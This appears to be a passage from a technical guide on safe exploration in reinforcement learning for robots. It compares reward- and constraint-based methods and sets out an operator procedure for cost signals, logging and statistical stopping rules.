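URSA treats safety as a constraint, but HaSD and DoDont build it into the reward. Neither sets a cost budget, so a large enough reward for new behaviour can outweigh the safety information. To use that information with SWEET, ActSafe or SOOPER, an operator first has to turn it into a cost signal and check that signal against known hazards.

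### Planning a run

The following procedure is for an operator who is about to start an exploration phase.

1. **List the irreversible outcomes.** Include injuries, damage and places from which the robot cannot return. For each one, note which sensor would detect it and whether the simulator contains it. If even one occurrence is unacceptable, an expected-cost budget is not enough. Block the outcome physically, for example with a gate across the stairs, or remove the actions that lead to it.

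2. **Choose the promise.** If the agent explores in a simulator and the operator keeps only the data, accidents during exploration do no harm. If the finished policy will run on a real robot, it must be safe by then. If a new policy will learn on the real robot, the task phase must be safe as well. If the robot itself does the exploring, every episode must be safe from the first.

3. **Check the prior knowledge.** Safe exploration usually requires a baseline policy with a measured cost. If the true accident rate were 1 in 1,000 episodes, a run of about 3,000 independent episodes would still have a 5 per cent chance of containing no accident. A hundred clean episodes are therefore weak evidence that accidents are rare. For a guide from a simulator, compare stopping distances and sensor readings with the real robot's. Then place the robot near each known hazard, under supervision, and confirm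 that the cost signal responds.

4. **Log costs throughout training.** Record the total for each episode as well as the average, and include warm-up and pre-training. Note which policy was in control at each unsafe step. Keep the raw sensor data, so that someone can recalculate the costs if a hazard turns out to be missing from the signal.

5. **Set a stopping rule before the first episode.** Stop at once after an irreversible outcome, or after any harm that the cost signal missed. For milder accidents, choose a number that would be unlikely if the policy were within its budget. With a budget of 0.1 accidents per episode, 100 episodes should contain about 10. If accidents are independent, 19 or more would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so 19 is a reasonable point at which to stop. If there are no such problems, end the phase when the current policy's state entropy, measured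 on fresh episodes, has stopped rising. After an accident, correct the cost signal before restarting, or the intrinsic reward may lead the robot straight back to the same hazard.
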